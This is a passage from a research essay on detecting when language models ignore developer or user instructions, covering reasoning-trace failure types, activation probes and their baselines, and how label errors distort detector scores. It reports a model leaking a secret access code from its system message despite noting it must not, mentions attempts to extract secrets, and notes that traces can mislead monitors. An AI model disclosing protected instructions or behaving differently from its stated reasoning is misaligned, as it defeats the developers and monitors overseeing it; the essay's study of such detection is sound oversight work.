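- In a realization failure, the trace settles the conflict correctly, but the response breaks the instruction anyway.

In one realization failure, the system message contained a secret access code and an instruction not to include it in the response. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model wrote in its trace that the access code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

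A program first checks whether the response followed the developer's instruction. If it did not, a judge model decides whether the program's verdict was fair, given what the instruction said, and the team discards unfair verdicts. In a second call, a judge reads the trace and answers yes-or-no questions about whether the trace identified each instruction, recognised the conflict, and gave priority to the right side. A fixed rule then maps the answers to one of the three failure types.

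That rule, which is in the appendix, doesn't quite match the definitions in the main text. Suppose a trace includes both "answer only in English" and "rewrite this in French", but gives no sign that the model noticed the clash. This is a resolution failure under the definitions but an identification failure under the rule. Kariyappa and Suh don't report comparing the judge's labels with human ones, so the boundary between these two types is uncertain.

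With that caution, the results suggest the same outcome can have different causes. The team tested three models on 541 conflicts over checkable rules, such as capital letters or required words, and on 1,860 safety conflicts, such as attempts to extract a secret. They also put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two instructions. On the checkable rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mostly at resolution when no exchanges separated the instructions, and increasingly at identification as more were added. On the safety conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at realization.

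In these conflicts, an instruction competes with a user's request, but the same three types could apply when it competes with a habit. Suppose the user asks for prose and the model writes a bulleted list. In its trace, the model may never mention the request, may mention it but argue that a list is clearer, or may plan to write prose. If the model normally uses bullets here and can write prose on request, all three cases pass the three-part test. The trace adds information about how the habit prevailed. This matters for building a detector, because a probe for signs of conflict may find none when the model never took the request into account.

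Traces can mislead, however, and Kariyappa and Suh treat them as evidence rather than an infallible record of the computation. In a separate experiment, the system message required Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for a French version of the previous response. Compliance fell from 62% with one intervening exchange to zero with eight. But when the team asked the model directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. So even if an instruction is missing from a trace, the model may still be able to find it. An ability check for long conversations needs as many exchanges as the original prompt, or models that have the ability only in short conversations will pass.

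### What programs and people can establish

Programs make it easy to compare responses with and without the instruction. Rana drew another 40,000 responses without the ban, and the same text search can label both sets. A researcher can also calculate P₀ from the model's probabilities, without using these responses. A program can run an ability check on every prompt if someone has designed suitable controls.

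But the program can compare only the pattern it was written to find. If the user asks for blunt criticism and the model wraps it in praise, a search for "great work" may find that phrase far less often than without the instruction, even though the model still praises the work in other words. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model had stopped adding praise.

A person can see that two responses share a softened tone or a way of reasoning even if they have no sentence in common. Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance versus Sensibility*, study prompts that request one type of reasoning when the task usually brings out another. An annotator who knows both types can recognise the usual one in an unfamiliar argument.

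To tell an override from an ordinary failure, annotators need to see what the model writes without the instruction. If they see only the response to the full prompt, they have to guess what the model usually does from their experience of other models. They may take a bulleted list for a habit, for example, when this model normally writes prose on the topic. Annotators could compare responses written with and without the instruction, not knowing which is which, and mark whether they show the same pattern. This at least doubles the reading, and adds more if the model's responses vary a lot between runs.

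People also have little basis for judging whether a model is able to follow an instruction. In a study by Zhan and colleagues, all five annotators agreed that "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" both require exactly N words, yet the models complied 12 percentage points less often with the second. An annotator who finds an instruction clear may assume that the model could have followed it and attribute the failure to a habit, and only more runs of the model can correct this mistake.

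Neither kind of label can show that a pattern comes from training. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) paired a user's instruction with earlier assistant turns they had written to demonstrate a different behaviour. If the instruction is to answer in French and all the earlier answers are in English, another English answer might come from a preference for English learned in training or from the earlier answers. Removing only the instruction doesn't show which, since the model would probably answer in English either way. The researcher has to remove the earlier answers as well and see whether the pattern remains.

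## Whether detectors tested on checkable instructions work on others

A company that tells its model to be tactful with customers might want a detector that warns when the model is about to ignore that instruction. Suppose the only detector available is a probe that a researcher trained and tested on banned words. Testing it on tact would require human labels. But the researcher can run an easier test that needs only program labels, by training the probe on some kinds of checkable instruction and testing it on another kind. If the probe fails this test, the company has little reason to trust it on tact.

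### New tasks and new types of instruction

Heo and colleagues tested this with linear probes on models that are now old. Their five types of instruction were to include certain words, avoid certain words, use a word at least a given number of times, leave placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. Each type came with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a limerick, so the team could split the training and test data in two ways.

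In one split, by task, the team trained the probe on 70 tasks and tested it on the other 30, with all five instruction types in both groups. For example, the probe might be trained on word bans for résumés and then have to predict whether the model would obey a word ban in a limerick. In the other split, by type, the team trained the probe on four types and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each type in turn.

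Probes that read the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks. On new types of instruction, their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Probes that read the last token of the finished response did no better on new types, scoring between 0.50 and 0.53.

Four types may be too few to learn from, so the team tried a larger set with 20 tasks per type. (The main text lists 25 types, but the appendix lists 23 in eight categories.) The average for each model was still between 0.44 and 0.57. Single categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but some of these figures rest on very few cases. The 0.94 is for Mistral-7B on punctuation, where the model succeeded on 6% of about 20 prompts, which is probably a single success.

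Heo and colleagues conclude that the activations may have no general "instruction-following" direction and that each type of instruction may have its own geometry, but their data also allow a less interesting explanation.

### What the type alone predicts

The models followed some of the five types of instruction much more often than others. LLaMA-2-13B included the required words 87% of the time, used a word often enough 92% of the time, and left enough placeholders 80% of the time, but it avoided forbidden words only 28% of the time and ended with the right phrase only 17% of the time. About 85% of the successes come from the three easy types and about 79% of the failures come from the two hard ones, so a predictor that used only these five rates, and nothing about the task or the model's activations, could rank the responses quite well.

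The appendix gives the success rates for all four models, so it is possible to calculate the AUROC of such a predictor:

| Model | Probe, new tasks | Type's success rate alone | Probe, new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The predictor does slightly better than the probe on every model. This comparison assumes that the reported scores pool the five types, as the description of the split suggests. It also gives the predictor a small advantage by using the rates from all 100 tasks. Even so, a probe could have got most of its score by detecting which type of instruction the prompt contained.

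Such a probe would also fail on new types, because recognising the type can't help rank test prompts that all share it. The drop from 0.83 to 0.56 would therefore be expected if each type had its own signal for success, but also if the probe had found no such signal. Scoring the probe on new tasks within one type at a time would distinguish these explanations. An AUROC of 0.8 among word bans alone would be good evidence that the probe had found a signal for success.

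Some evidence suggests that the probes detected more than the instruction type. Heo and colleagues shifted the models' activations along the probe's direction, which raised LLaMA-2-13B's success rate from 61% to 65%, while shifts in random directions lowered it to 54% on average. The gains over the unaltered models were two to six percentage points, and the team tuned the size of the shift for each model and instruction type. The direction seems related to following instructions, but these results don't show how well it predicts failures.

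### Detectors that read length

A detector that sees the finished response can also use its length to predict violations, without containing any information about the instruction. In their companion study of uncertainty, Heo and colleagues found that responses that broke an IFEval instruction tended to be longer than those that followed it.

Two common measures of a model's confidence show how this happens. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in the response, while perplexity is based on their average. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.8. A response of 50 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, and one of 100 tokens has a sequence probability of about 1 in 5 billion. Both have a perplexity of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If low sequence probability counts as a warning, the longer response looks far more suspicious, although the model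 gave each token the same probability in both.

On IFEval, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.61 for LLaMA-2-13B, and perplexity had 0.44. To test how much response length affected these results, the team had GPT-4 write correct and incorrect responses of similar length. Across the four models, the AUROC of sequence probability fell from between 0.61 and 0.63 on responses of natural length to between 0.42 and 0.48 on these, which is no better than chance.

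Length is also a poor signal for new instructions, because whether failures are longer or shorter depends on the instruction. Failures were longer than correct responses for instructions about punctuation and about how a response starts or ends, but correct responses were often longer for instructions about keywords or the language of the response. A detector tuned on the first group would tend to flag correct responses in the second. The same could happen with requests that no program can check, since a user probably wants more words when asking for a thorough explanation and fewer when asking for a brisk tone.

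Because task quality can also affect a model's stated confidence, the team kept only responses that GPT-4 had rated highly on the task. With quality and length controlled, linear probes still had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 when the errors were obvious, so they used more than length. When the errors were subtle, such as including only one of two required words, the AUROC fell to 0.51 to 0.58. The probes were tested on text that GPT-4 had written, so these figures measure how well they recognised violations, not how well they could have predicted them.

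Of the failures in the study, those on instructions to avoid punctuation come closest to overrides. The models obeyed these instructions only 10% to 24% of the time, yet their stated confidence separated success from failure relatively well. Heo and colleagues suggest that the models can detect the failure but can't avoid it because they learned from properly punctuated text. If so, overrides may be easier to detect than failures of skill, and averages over all of IFEval would understate how well a detector finds overrides. Nobody has tested this by sorting the failures by cause.

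### Why 0.80 is the baseline for 41 conflicts

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared their probe with a predictor that can't see the model's activations. They trained probes on their benchmark of 41 pairs of conflicting instructions to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the developer or the user. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, and programs supplied the labels. The best of three methods reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97.

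Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on developer-following cases and its accuracy on user-following cases. Guessing gives 0.5. When the team shuffled the labels and retrained the probe, balanced accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498.

The probe's 0.97 should be compared with 0.80 rather than 0.5. A second classifier reached 0.80 when the team trained it on a short description of each prompt: which of the 41 conflicts it contained, which of the five wordings the developer and the user had each used, and which of the two constraints came from the developer. The model follows the developer much more often in some conflicts than in others, so many outcomes can be predicted from the conflict alone. Activations at the end of the prompt must also contain information about which conflict it is, so a probe that scored 0.80 might have found only what anyone could read in the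 prompt. At most the remaining 17 percentage points can be attributed to other information in the activations.

Even the 17 points may be too high, because the baseline classifier adds separate contributions from the conflict and the direction and can't account for how they interact. Suppose the model always writes with normal capitalization, whether the developer or the user asks for it. It then follows the developer in one direction and the user in the other. The conflict alone doesn't predict whom the model follows, and the direction must contribute the same amount for all 41 conflicts, so the classifier can't represent this pattern. A strong habit would produce the same pattern. A classifier with one entry for each combination of conflict and direction would capture it and would probably score above 0.80.

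The team repeated the probing on two other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracy was 0.951 against a baseline of 0.750, and on gpt-oss-20b it was 0.930 against 0.770. The Qwen figure comes from the last token of the response and the gpt-oss figure from the first, so neither measures prediction from the prompt alone.

On these two models, the team also trained probes on one category of constraint and tested them on another. The average balanced accuracy was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 when they trained and tested probes on the same category. These results, from a different setting and newer models, agree with those of the word-ban study. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose constraints that a program could verify, so they leave open whether their findings extend to conflicts over meaning or safety.

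### Later detectors and where their labels came from

Three more recent studies all got their labels from conditions that a program can check, so they may not offer better evidence of general detectors than the earlier studies.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with conflicts over language, word count, sentence count, and the presence or frequency of keywords. Each label recorded whether the response obeyed the instruction with priority, the other instruction, or neither. The AUROC was above 0.89, but Zeng micro-averaged it, pooling the scores for all three labels, which gives high values when one label dominates. If 80% of responses obey the other instruction, 10% the one with priority and 10% neither, a predictor that ignores the prompt and always gives these outcomes scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a micro-averaged AUROC of 0.85. Zeng's labels were also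 unbalanced, and the main results include no comparison with such a predictor.

Zeng then compared the weights of probes trained on different kinds of conflict. Some prompts set a developer against a user, while others attributed the two instructions to people of different status, such as a chief executive and an intern. The probe weights for developer-user conflicts pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to those for status conflicts, even though both kinds used the same five types of constraint. This suggests that a probe may not carry over even when only the source of the instruction changes. The evidence is weak, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that three methods trained on the same conflicts also gave nearly unrelated directions, yet all three predicted the outcomes. Testing each probe on the other kind of conflict would show whether it carries over.

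The most encouraging result comes from Ma and colleagues, whose detector reads a model's activations over a finished response. They trained it on eight kinds of constraint, including JSON output, letter case and sentence count, and tested it on three kinds of task absent from training: language detection, translation and verb extraction. A rule-based program assigned the labels, and people audited random samples. With the threshold set to catch 95% of violations, the false-alarm rates for the five models ranged from 3% to 35% on familiar constraints and from 10% to 45% on new ones, still far below the 95% expected by chance.

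The team's other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is harder to interpret and a worse guide than the false-alarm rate, because random guessing gets a score equal to the share of responses that are violations. On the new tasks with Phi-3, the detector scored 97.7%, but five rival methods scored between 90% and 96% while raising false alarms on at least 71% of compliant responses.

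This detector may have transferred when the probes of Heo and colleagues didn't because it uses a small neural network instead of a linear probe and averages the activations over the whole response. Its training data may also have helped, since all the violations arise when a user contradicts a developer and so share a structure that simple failures to use a keyword lack. But the detector may also have relied on recognising whether the prompt contained two instructions. Half of the training prompts contain no conflicting instruction from the user, and the model presumably complied with most of those, so this shortcut could make the detector considerably more accurate. Testing it only on prompts with a conflict would rule this out. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiable conflicts may not represent complex policies or subjective requirements.

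The choice of baseline matters even more in Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, which used Llama-3.1-8B after training it to leave five ingredients out of recipes. A probe read the prompt and predicted which of the five would be absent from the recipe, and a text search supplied the labels. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome over all the ingredients would be right 65% of the time, which makes the probe look impressive. But the model avoided heavy cream in 94% of recipes and garlic in only 19%. Predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient separately gives

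(81 + 73 + 94 + 72 + 67) / 5 = 77.4%

so the probe gained only 6.4 percentage points from information about the particular dish. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its behaviour better than the probe did, with 87.8% accuracy.

Nearly all of the probe's gain came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use depends heavily on the dish. A Scandinavian salmon recipe contains no soy sauce whether or not training discouraged it, so the probe may have detected only the cuisine. Agarwal therefore treats the 6.4 points as an upper limit on the gain from detecting the constraint. The study also didn't test overrides, since the constraint came from training and the prompt contained no instruction to avoid anything. Detectors of banned words could still have the same problem, since a response may lack a banned word simply because the topic didn't call for it.

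Probes that read the prompt may also work less well on reasoning models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tested probes that predict whether GPT-OSS-20B will answer correctly with its reasoning set to high. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64, and a small neural network had 0.76. The network lost this advantage when the probes predicted success rates, so a more flexible probe doesn't reliably solve the problem. These probes predicted correctness rather than obedience, but a detector that worked on an older model that answers directly still needs a new test before anyone uses it on one that reasons first.

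### A detector with both kinds of label

The direct test would be to label the same set of responses once by program and once by people, then compare one detector's scores on the two sets of labels. No published study appears to have done this.

The nearest is Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit of methods for checking text against written rules. The team built a simple detector from ten labelled pairs of texts by subtracting the average activations for texts that break a rule from the average for texts that follow it. They applied it to 14 benchmarks, including IFEval, which has program labels, and AIReg-Bench, which has labels from human experts. They also trained bag-of-words classifiers, which count words but never see the rule:

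| Benchmark | Labels | Activation detector, AUROC | Word-count classifier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Program | 0.628 | 0.574 |
| AIReg-Bench | Human experts | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The detector scores 0.943 on AIReg-Bench, which has human labels, and 0.628 on the benchmark labeled by a program. This gap doesn't show how much the type of label matters, because the two benchmarks also contain different texts and different rules. The high score on AIReg-Bench is also no evidence that the detector can judge compliance, because a method that only counts words in the texts, and never uses the rule, scores even higher.

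Sadhu and colleagues found that transfer depended on how different the new material was. They pooled eleven datasets on regulation and on harmful content, and tested the detector on each dataset after leaving it out of training. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when the training data included examples from the same dataset. A word-count classifier also averaged 0.728. When they left out all the datasets of one family, the AUROC on that family fell to about 0.5.

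The audit includes a test that needs few human labels. The team deleted the rule from each case or replaced it with another, and the accuracy of every fast detector they tried stayed about the same. One detector correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdict hardly changed when the team replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour. Researchers could test override detectors the same way. If the user's instruction changes from "be tactful" to "be blunt", a harsh response is no longer a violation, so the score from a detector that reads finished responses should fall. If the score stays the same, the detector is responding to harshness rather than disobedience. Passing this test wouldn't prove that a detector is accurate, but failing it would be enough to reject the detector.

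A suitable set of instructions for the direct test may already exist. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has 642 constraints, each tagged by whether it can be checked by a program, by a judge model with written criteria, or only by a person. Other tags record whether a constraint goes against what models do by default. To assign these, the team withheld each constraint from nine model set-ups and checked whether at least five agreed, which happened for 287 constraints. Among the constraints that go against a default, a researcher could train a detector on those a program can check and test it on the rest. The benchmark doesn't yet score the constraints that only a person can judge, so those would still need annotators.

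### From word bans to tact

Probes failed to transfer between some types of checkable instruction, which makes transfer to uncheckable instructions doubtful. A probe trained on required keywords and placeholders didn't work on word bans, although all of these concern particular strings in a text. A request for tact differs from these instructions more than they differ from each other. And if the probes did well on familiar types mainly by recognising the type, they won't work on a new type, whether or not a program can check it.

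But this inference from one kind of transfer to another has some gaps. The difference between instructions a program can check and those it can't needn't correspond to any division inside the model. For example, "Do not use bullet points" and "write this as a flowing letter" may both conflict with the same habit of making lists, though only the first is easy to check. A detector that responds to that habit might transfer between them, even if it fails on an instruction to end with a particular phrase. None of the experiments grouped instructions by the habit they oppose.

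Heo and colleagues also didn't sort the failures by cause. A model may leave out a closing phrase because it lost track of the instruction, and use a forbidden word because the topic makes that word likely. If failures have different causes, there is no reason to expect a probe trained on one kind to predict another. Overrides share a kind of cause, so a probe trained only on them might transfer better.

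Even if a detector works across different types of checkable instructions, it may not work on instructions that a program can't check. Ma and colleagues may have found a signal that appears whenever a model obeys the wrong party, but their tests can't show whether it appears when a model softens criticism that the user wanted blunt.

### A detector for a fixed set of instructions

Heo and colleagues point out that developers may not need a general detector, because a product often has the same few instructions for every task. A nutrition assistant might always have to avoid certain foods, for example, so its developer only needs a detector that works on new requests under the same rules. The test on new tasks is the relevant one for that purpose, even if the detector fails on new types of instruction.

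This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the score within each type more important. If a product has only one instruction, the instruction type is the same in every case, so it can't help predict violations. A pooled AUROC of 0.83 that comes mostly from differences between types doesn't show that a detector can tell which requests will lead to a violation of that instruction.

The benefit also depends on whether a program can check the instruction. If it can, the detector adds little more than an early warning. If it can't, the developer can pay people to label responses to that instruction alone. IF-RewardBench cost roughly $2.50 per response, and at that rate 1,000 labels would cost about $2,500, which many companies could afford. The developer could then train and test the detector on the kind of cases it will be used for, without assuming that results on word bans apply to them.

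A detector needs to be checked again when the setting changes, even if the instruction stays the same. Sadhu and colleagues could sometimes reuse their detector's direction in a new domain, but not its threshold. When they used one threshold for all domains, the false-alarm rate rose to between 77% and 94%. So a developer who moves a tact detector from billing complaints to medical appointments would need at least enough new human labels to set a new threshold.

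## How gaps and errors in the labels change a detector's score

A test set can leave out some kinds of override and mislabel some that it includes. Program labels have both problems. They leave out overrides of a request for tact, and a whole-word search for "gravity" marks an answer that says "gravitational" as compliant. Collecting more labels from the same program doesn't fix either problem.

### Overrides missing from the test set

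Let c be the share of real overrides that a program can check. If a detector catches a share S_c of these and a share S_u of the rest, its true sensitivity is

S = c × S_c + (1 − c) × S_u

A test on checkable conflicts measures only S_c, so it overstates the true figure by

S_c − S = (1 − c) × (S_c − S_u)

Suppose a program can check 30% of real overrides, and a detector catches 85% of those and 45% of the rest. A test using only the overrides the program can check would give a sensitivity of 85%, but the true figure is 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 45% = 57%. This error can occur even if every label is correct, and a larger test of the same kind would only measure the 85% more precisely.

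Flags are also less often correct on the instructions that the test left out. Suppose that 10% of responses are overrides and the false-alarm rate is 10%, both for instructions that a program can check and for those it can't. Then 49% of the flags on checkable instructions are correct, compared with 33% on the others.

The gap disappears if the detector works equally well on both groups. If the detector does better on the overrides that programs can't check, the test understates its performance. Nobody has measured c or S_u for override detectors. But probes often fail to transfer even between types of checkable instruction, so it would be unwise to assume that S_u is as high as S_c.

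Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein asked in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978) why many diagnostic tests that first seemed promising had proved valueless. One reason was that studies had included too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease, which can make a test look better than it is.

The effect can be large. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. Some were attending for routine screening, and others had come to a clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal. All of them had a closer examination, with a biopsy if it found anything suspicious, and the smear test scored very differently in the two settings:

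| Setting | Women with disease | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 40% |
| Routine screening | 5% | 70% | 6% |

A study done only in the clinic would have overstated the test's sensitivity in screening by 23 percentage points, but also greatly overstated the false alarms. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe this pattern as typical when a test moves from a high-risk population to a low-risk one.

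A benchmark of deliberate conflicts resembles the clinic because overrides are common in it and many are probably obvious. If detectors behave like medical tests, a detector developed on such a benchmark will miss more overrides and raise fewer false alarms in everyday use than on the benchmark. This prediction rests only on the analogy and still needs to be measured.

Selection can also occur with human labels. If researchers discard the responses on which annotators disagree, the remaining responses are likely to be easier for a detector too. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* does something similar to illustrate spectrum bias. It drops the 241 blood samples with intermediate results on the reference test and keeps the 615 clear-cut ones.

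### When annotators read mostly flagged responses

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may send annotators every response that the detector flags and only a few of the others. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 responses are overrides, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 800 overrides and 900 other responses. The 8,300 responses it doesn't flag include 200 overrides.

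If annotators read all 1,700 flagged responses and a random tenth of the rest, they should find about 20 of the 200 overrides the detector missed. Among the labelled cases, the detector has then caught 800 of 820 overrides, an apparent sensitivity of 98%. Its apparent false-alarm rate is 900 out of 1,710, or 53%. Even if the annotators made no mistakes, both figures are much too high because most of the unflagged responses were never labelled.

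This is called verification bias. Begg and Greenes (1983) warned that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias a test's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears). They also showed how to correct for this bias under assumptions about how researchers chose the cases to verify. In the example, counting each override found among the unflagged responses as ten restores the true 800 out of 1,000.

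The adjustment depends heavily on a few cases. If annotators read only 83 of the unflagged responses, they should find about two overrides, each representing 100 overrides among all the unflagged responses. Finding one instead of two would raise the estimated sensitivity from 80% to 89%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe this weakness in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. They also cite a review in which only 51 of 112 diagnostic studies published between 1978 and 1993 had corrected for verification bias.

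Such weighting cannot fix a test that relies on program labels alone. Weighting lets one unflagged response represent others like it, but a program labels none of the overrides of a request for tact, so the test has no labeled examples of them to weight.

### Wrong labels unrelated to the detector's mistakes

Now suppose that every response has a label but some labels are wrong. Medical researchers call a fallible source of labels an imperfect reference standard. In the same invented set, let the labels find 70% of the overrides and correctly clear 98% of the other responses:

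| | Labelled override | Labelled no override | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True overrides | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Other responses | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 880 | 9,120 | 10,000 |

The simplest case is one in which the label errors are independent of the detector. It then flags 80% of the true overrides whether or not the labels found them, and 10% of the other responses whether or not their labels are right. Write r for the share of responses that are overrides, a for the share of overrides that the labels find, b for the share of other responses that they wrongly call overrides, S for the detector's sensitivity and F for its false-alarm rate. The test then reports

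apparent sensitivity = [r a S + (1 − r) b F] / [r a + (1 − r) b]

apparent false-alarm rate = [r (1 − a) S + (1 − r)(1 − b) F] / [r (1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − b)]

With the counts from the table, the apparent sensitivity is (0.8 × 700 + 0.1 × 180) / 880 = 578 / 880 = 65.7%. The apparent false-alarm rate is (0.8 × 300 + 0.1 × 8,820) / 9,120 = 1,122 / 9,120 = 12.3%. The detector looks worse than it is on both measures. Of the 1,122 apparent false alarms, 240 are overrides that the detector correctly flagged but the labels missed.

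The fall in sensitivity comes entirely from the 180 obedient responses with the wrong label. If the labels still missed 30% of the overrides but marked every obedient response correctly, the apparent sensitivity would be 560 / 700 = 80%, which is the true value. Because obedient responses are so much more common than overrides, a program that wrongly rejects a small share of them can distort apparent sensitivity more than one that misses a large share of the overrides.

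Label errors distort the score more as overrides become rarer. With only 200 overrides in the 10,000 responses, the same labels would correctly mark 140 of them and wrongly mark 196 other responses. The same detector would flag about 132 of these 336 responses, so its sensitivity would appear to be 39%. Someone who tested the detector on an old model and then on one that overrides instructions less often might conclude that it had stopped working.

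Independent errors have a similar effect on the AUROC. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked this out for methods that use a model's uncertainty to predict wrong answers. Their result simplifies to

apparent AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here p is the share of cases labelled as overrides that really are overrides, and q is the share of the remaining cases that really are not overrides. In the example, p is 700 / 880 = 0.795 and q is 8,820 / 9,120 = 0.967, so p + q − 1 is about 0.76. With these labels, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.81, and a perfect detector scores 0.88. But a better detector still tends to score above a worse one, so such labels can be good enough for comparing detectors even when the scores are wrong.

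Random slips by annotators have the same effect. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds that when experts have to interpret both a medical test and its reference, unreliable readings lead to underestimates of sensitivity and specificity. The size of the underestimate depends on kappa and on how common the condition is.

If researchers know the labels' error rates, for instance from a careful audit of a sample, they can reverse the calculation. Let N be the number of responses, G the number that the detector flagged, L the number labelled as overrides, and M the number that the detector flagged but the labels cleared. Then

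S = [(1 − b) G − M] / (L − b N)

In the example, this gives (0.98 × 1,700 − 1,122) / (880 − 200) = 544 / 680 = 80%, the true value.

In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues used simulations to test this correction, which Staquet and colleagues had proposed. It worked well when the test and the reference made independent errors, but could produce impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people had the condition. Overrides may well make up less than 10% of cases in a model that usually obeys. In one of the paper's real datasets, the correction raised the sensitivity of a test for precancerous cells from 65% to 89%, so an imperfect reference can make a good test look mediocre. The 89% is right only if the test's errors were independent of those of the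 biopsy used as its reference.

### Wrong labels that match the detector's mistakes

It is a strong assumption that a detector's errors are independent of the errors in its labels. Obesity can lower the level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer, so two PSA tests may miss cancer in the same obese patients. If researchers judge a new PSA test by an older one, these shared misses count as agreement.

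In another example, the labels are the same, but the detector tends to miss the overrides that the labels miss. It flags 665 of the 700 overrides that the labels find, but only 35 of the other 300. It still flags 10% of the responses without an override, including 18 of the 180 wrongly labeled as overrides. Its true sensitivity is (665 + 35) / 1,000 = 70%, but its apparent sensitivity is (665 + 18) / 880 = 77.6%.

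The general formula has separate rates for each group. If the detector flags a share S₁ of the overrides that the labels find, a share S₀ of those they miss, and a share F₁ of the responses that they wrongly call overrides, then

true sensitivity = a S₁ + (1 − a) S₀

apparent sensitivity = [r a S₁ + (1 − r) b F₁] / [r a + (1 − r) b]

The apparent sensitivity doesn't depend on S₀. It would stay at 77.6% even if the detector missed all 300 overrides that the labels miss.

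Shared errors can also reverse a comparison between detectors:

| | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True false-alarm rate | Apparent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with independent errors | 80% | 65.7% | 10% | 12.3% |
| Detector with shared errors | 70% | 77.6% | 10% | 10.1% |

A researcher who trusted these labels would choose the worse detector. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that the estimated difference in sensitivity between two tests was strongly biased only in this situation, where one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not.

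Correcting for imperfect labels makes the estimate less accurate for the detector with shared errors. The corrected figure is (0.98 × 1,600 − 917) / 680 = 95.7%, much further from the true 70% than the uncorrected 77.6%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues likewise found that the corrections performed poorly when the test and the reference made related errors.

Shared errors can also lower a detector's apparent score. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy*, considered a test and a reference that both had 80% sensitivity and specificity, with a moderate tendency to make the same mistakes. The test's apparent sensitivity was too low when the disease was rare and too high when it was common. The invented detector behaves similarly. If only 200 of the 10,000 responses were overrides, its apparent sensitivity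 would be about 45% instead of the true 70%, because obedient responses wrongly labelled as overrides would outnumber the correctly labelled overrides.

### How a detector comes to share the label's errors

A probe trained on program labels is at particular risk because it is trained to reproduce those labels, including the wrong ones. If some prompts tend to produce "gravitational", which the whole-word search passes, the probe may learn to give those prompts a low score. When the researcher tests it on new prompts labeled by the same program, these mistakes count as correct.

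Testing on unseen cases doesn't reveal the error, since the program makes the same error when it labels the training and test sets. The researcher needs test labels from a source that doesn't share the error. A second program that matches stems might be enough to catch "gravitational", but a person would have to recognise a paraphrase that defeats the purpose of the ban.

A detector can share errors with its labels even without training on them. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question-answering datasets, changing only how they labelled the answers. Some labels came from ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. One common version of ROUGE-L favours short answers, and sequence probability also treats short answers as more certain. A predictor that used only answer length competed well with the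 uncertainty methods when the labels were based on word overlap or similarity, but ranked last when judge models supplied the labels.

Santilli and colleagues also had four annotators label each of 450 answers, and the judge models agreed best with these human labels. The questions were short and factual and had reference answers, so the result may not hold for judgments of tact. They also warn that using the same language model as both judge and part of the detector is likely to create its own shared errors.

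Answer quality is a likely source of errors in human labels, because it can sway annotators. A detector that relies on the model's stated confidence may make similar errors, since Heo and colleagues found that one model's confidence depended more on the quality of an answer than on whether the answer followed the instruction.

Suppose the 180 wrongly labelled responses in the invented set are obedient but clumsy, and the first detector, with 80% sensitivity, flags 126 of them instead of 18. Its apparent sensitivity rises from 65.7% to (560 + 126) / 880 = 78.0%, although it catches no more overrides and its true false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 11.2%. No published study appears to have measured how large this effect is for human labels of overrides.

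Annotators can also copy the detector's errors if they see its score before they decide. Ransohoff and Feinstein identified the same danger in medicine, where a test may look more accurate than it is if the doctors who interpret it and those who make the diagnosis don't work independently. Hiding the score prevents this, but clumsy prose can still affect both the annotators' labels and the detector's score.

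### When the true label depends on the reading

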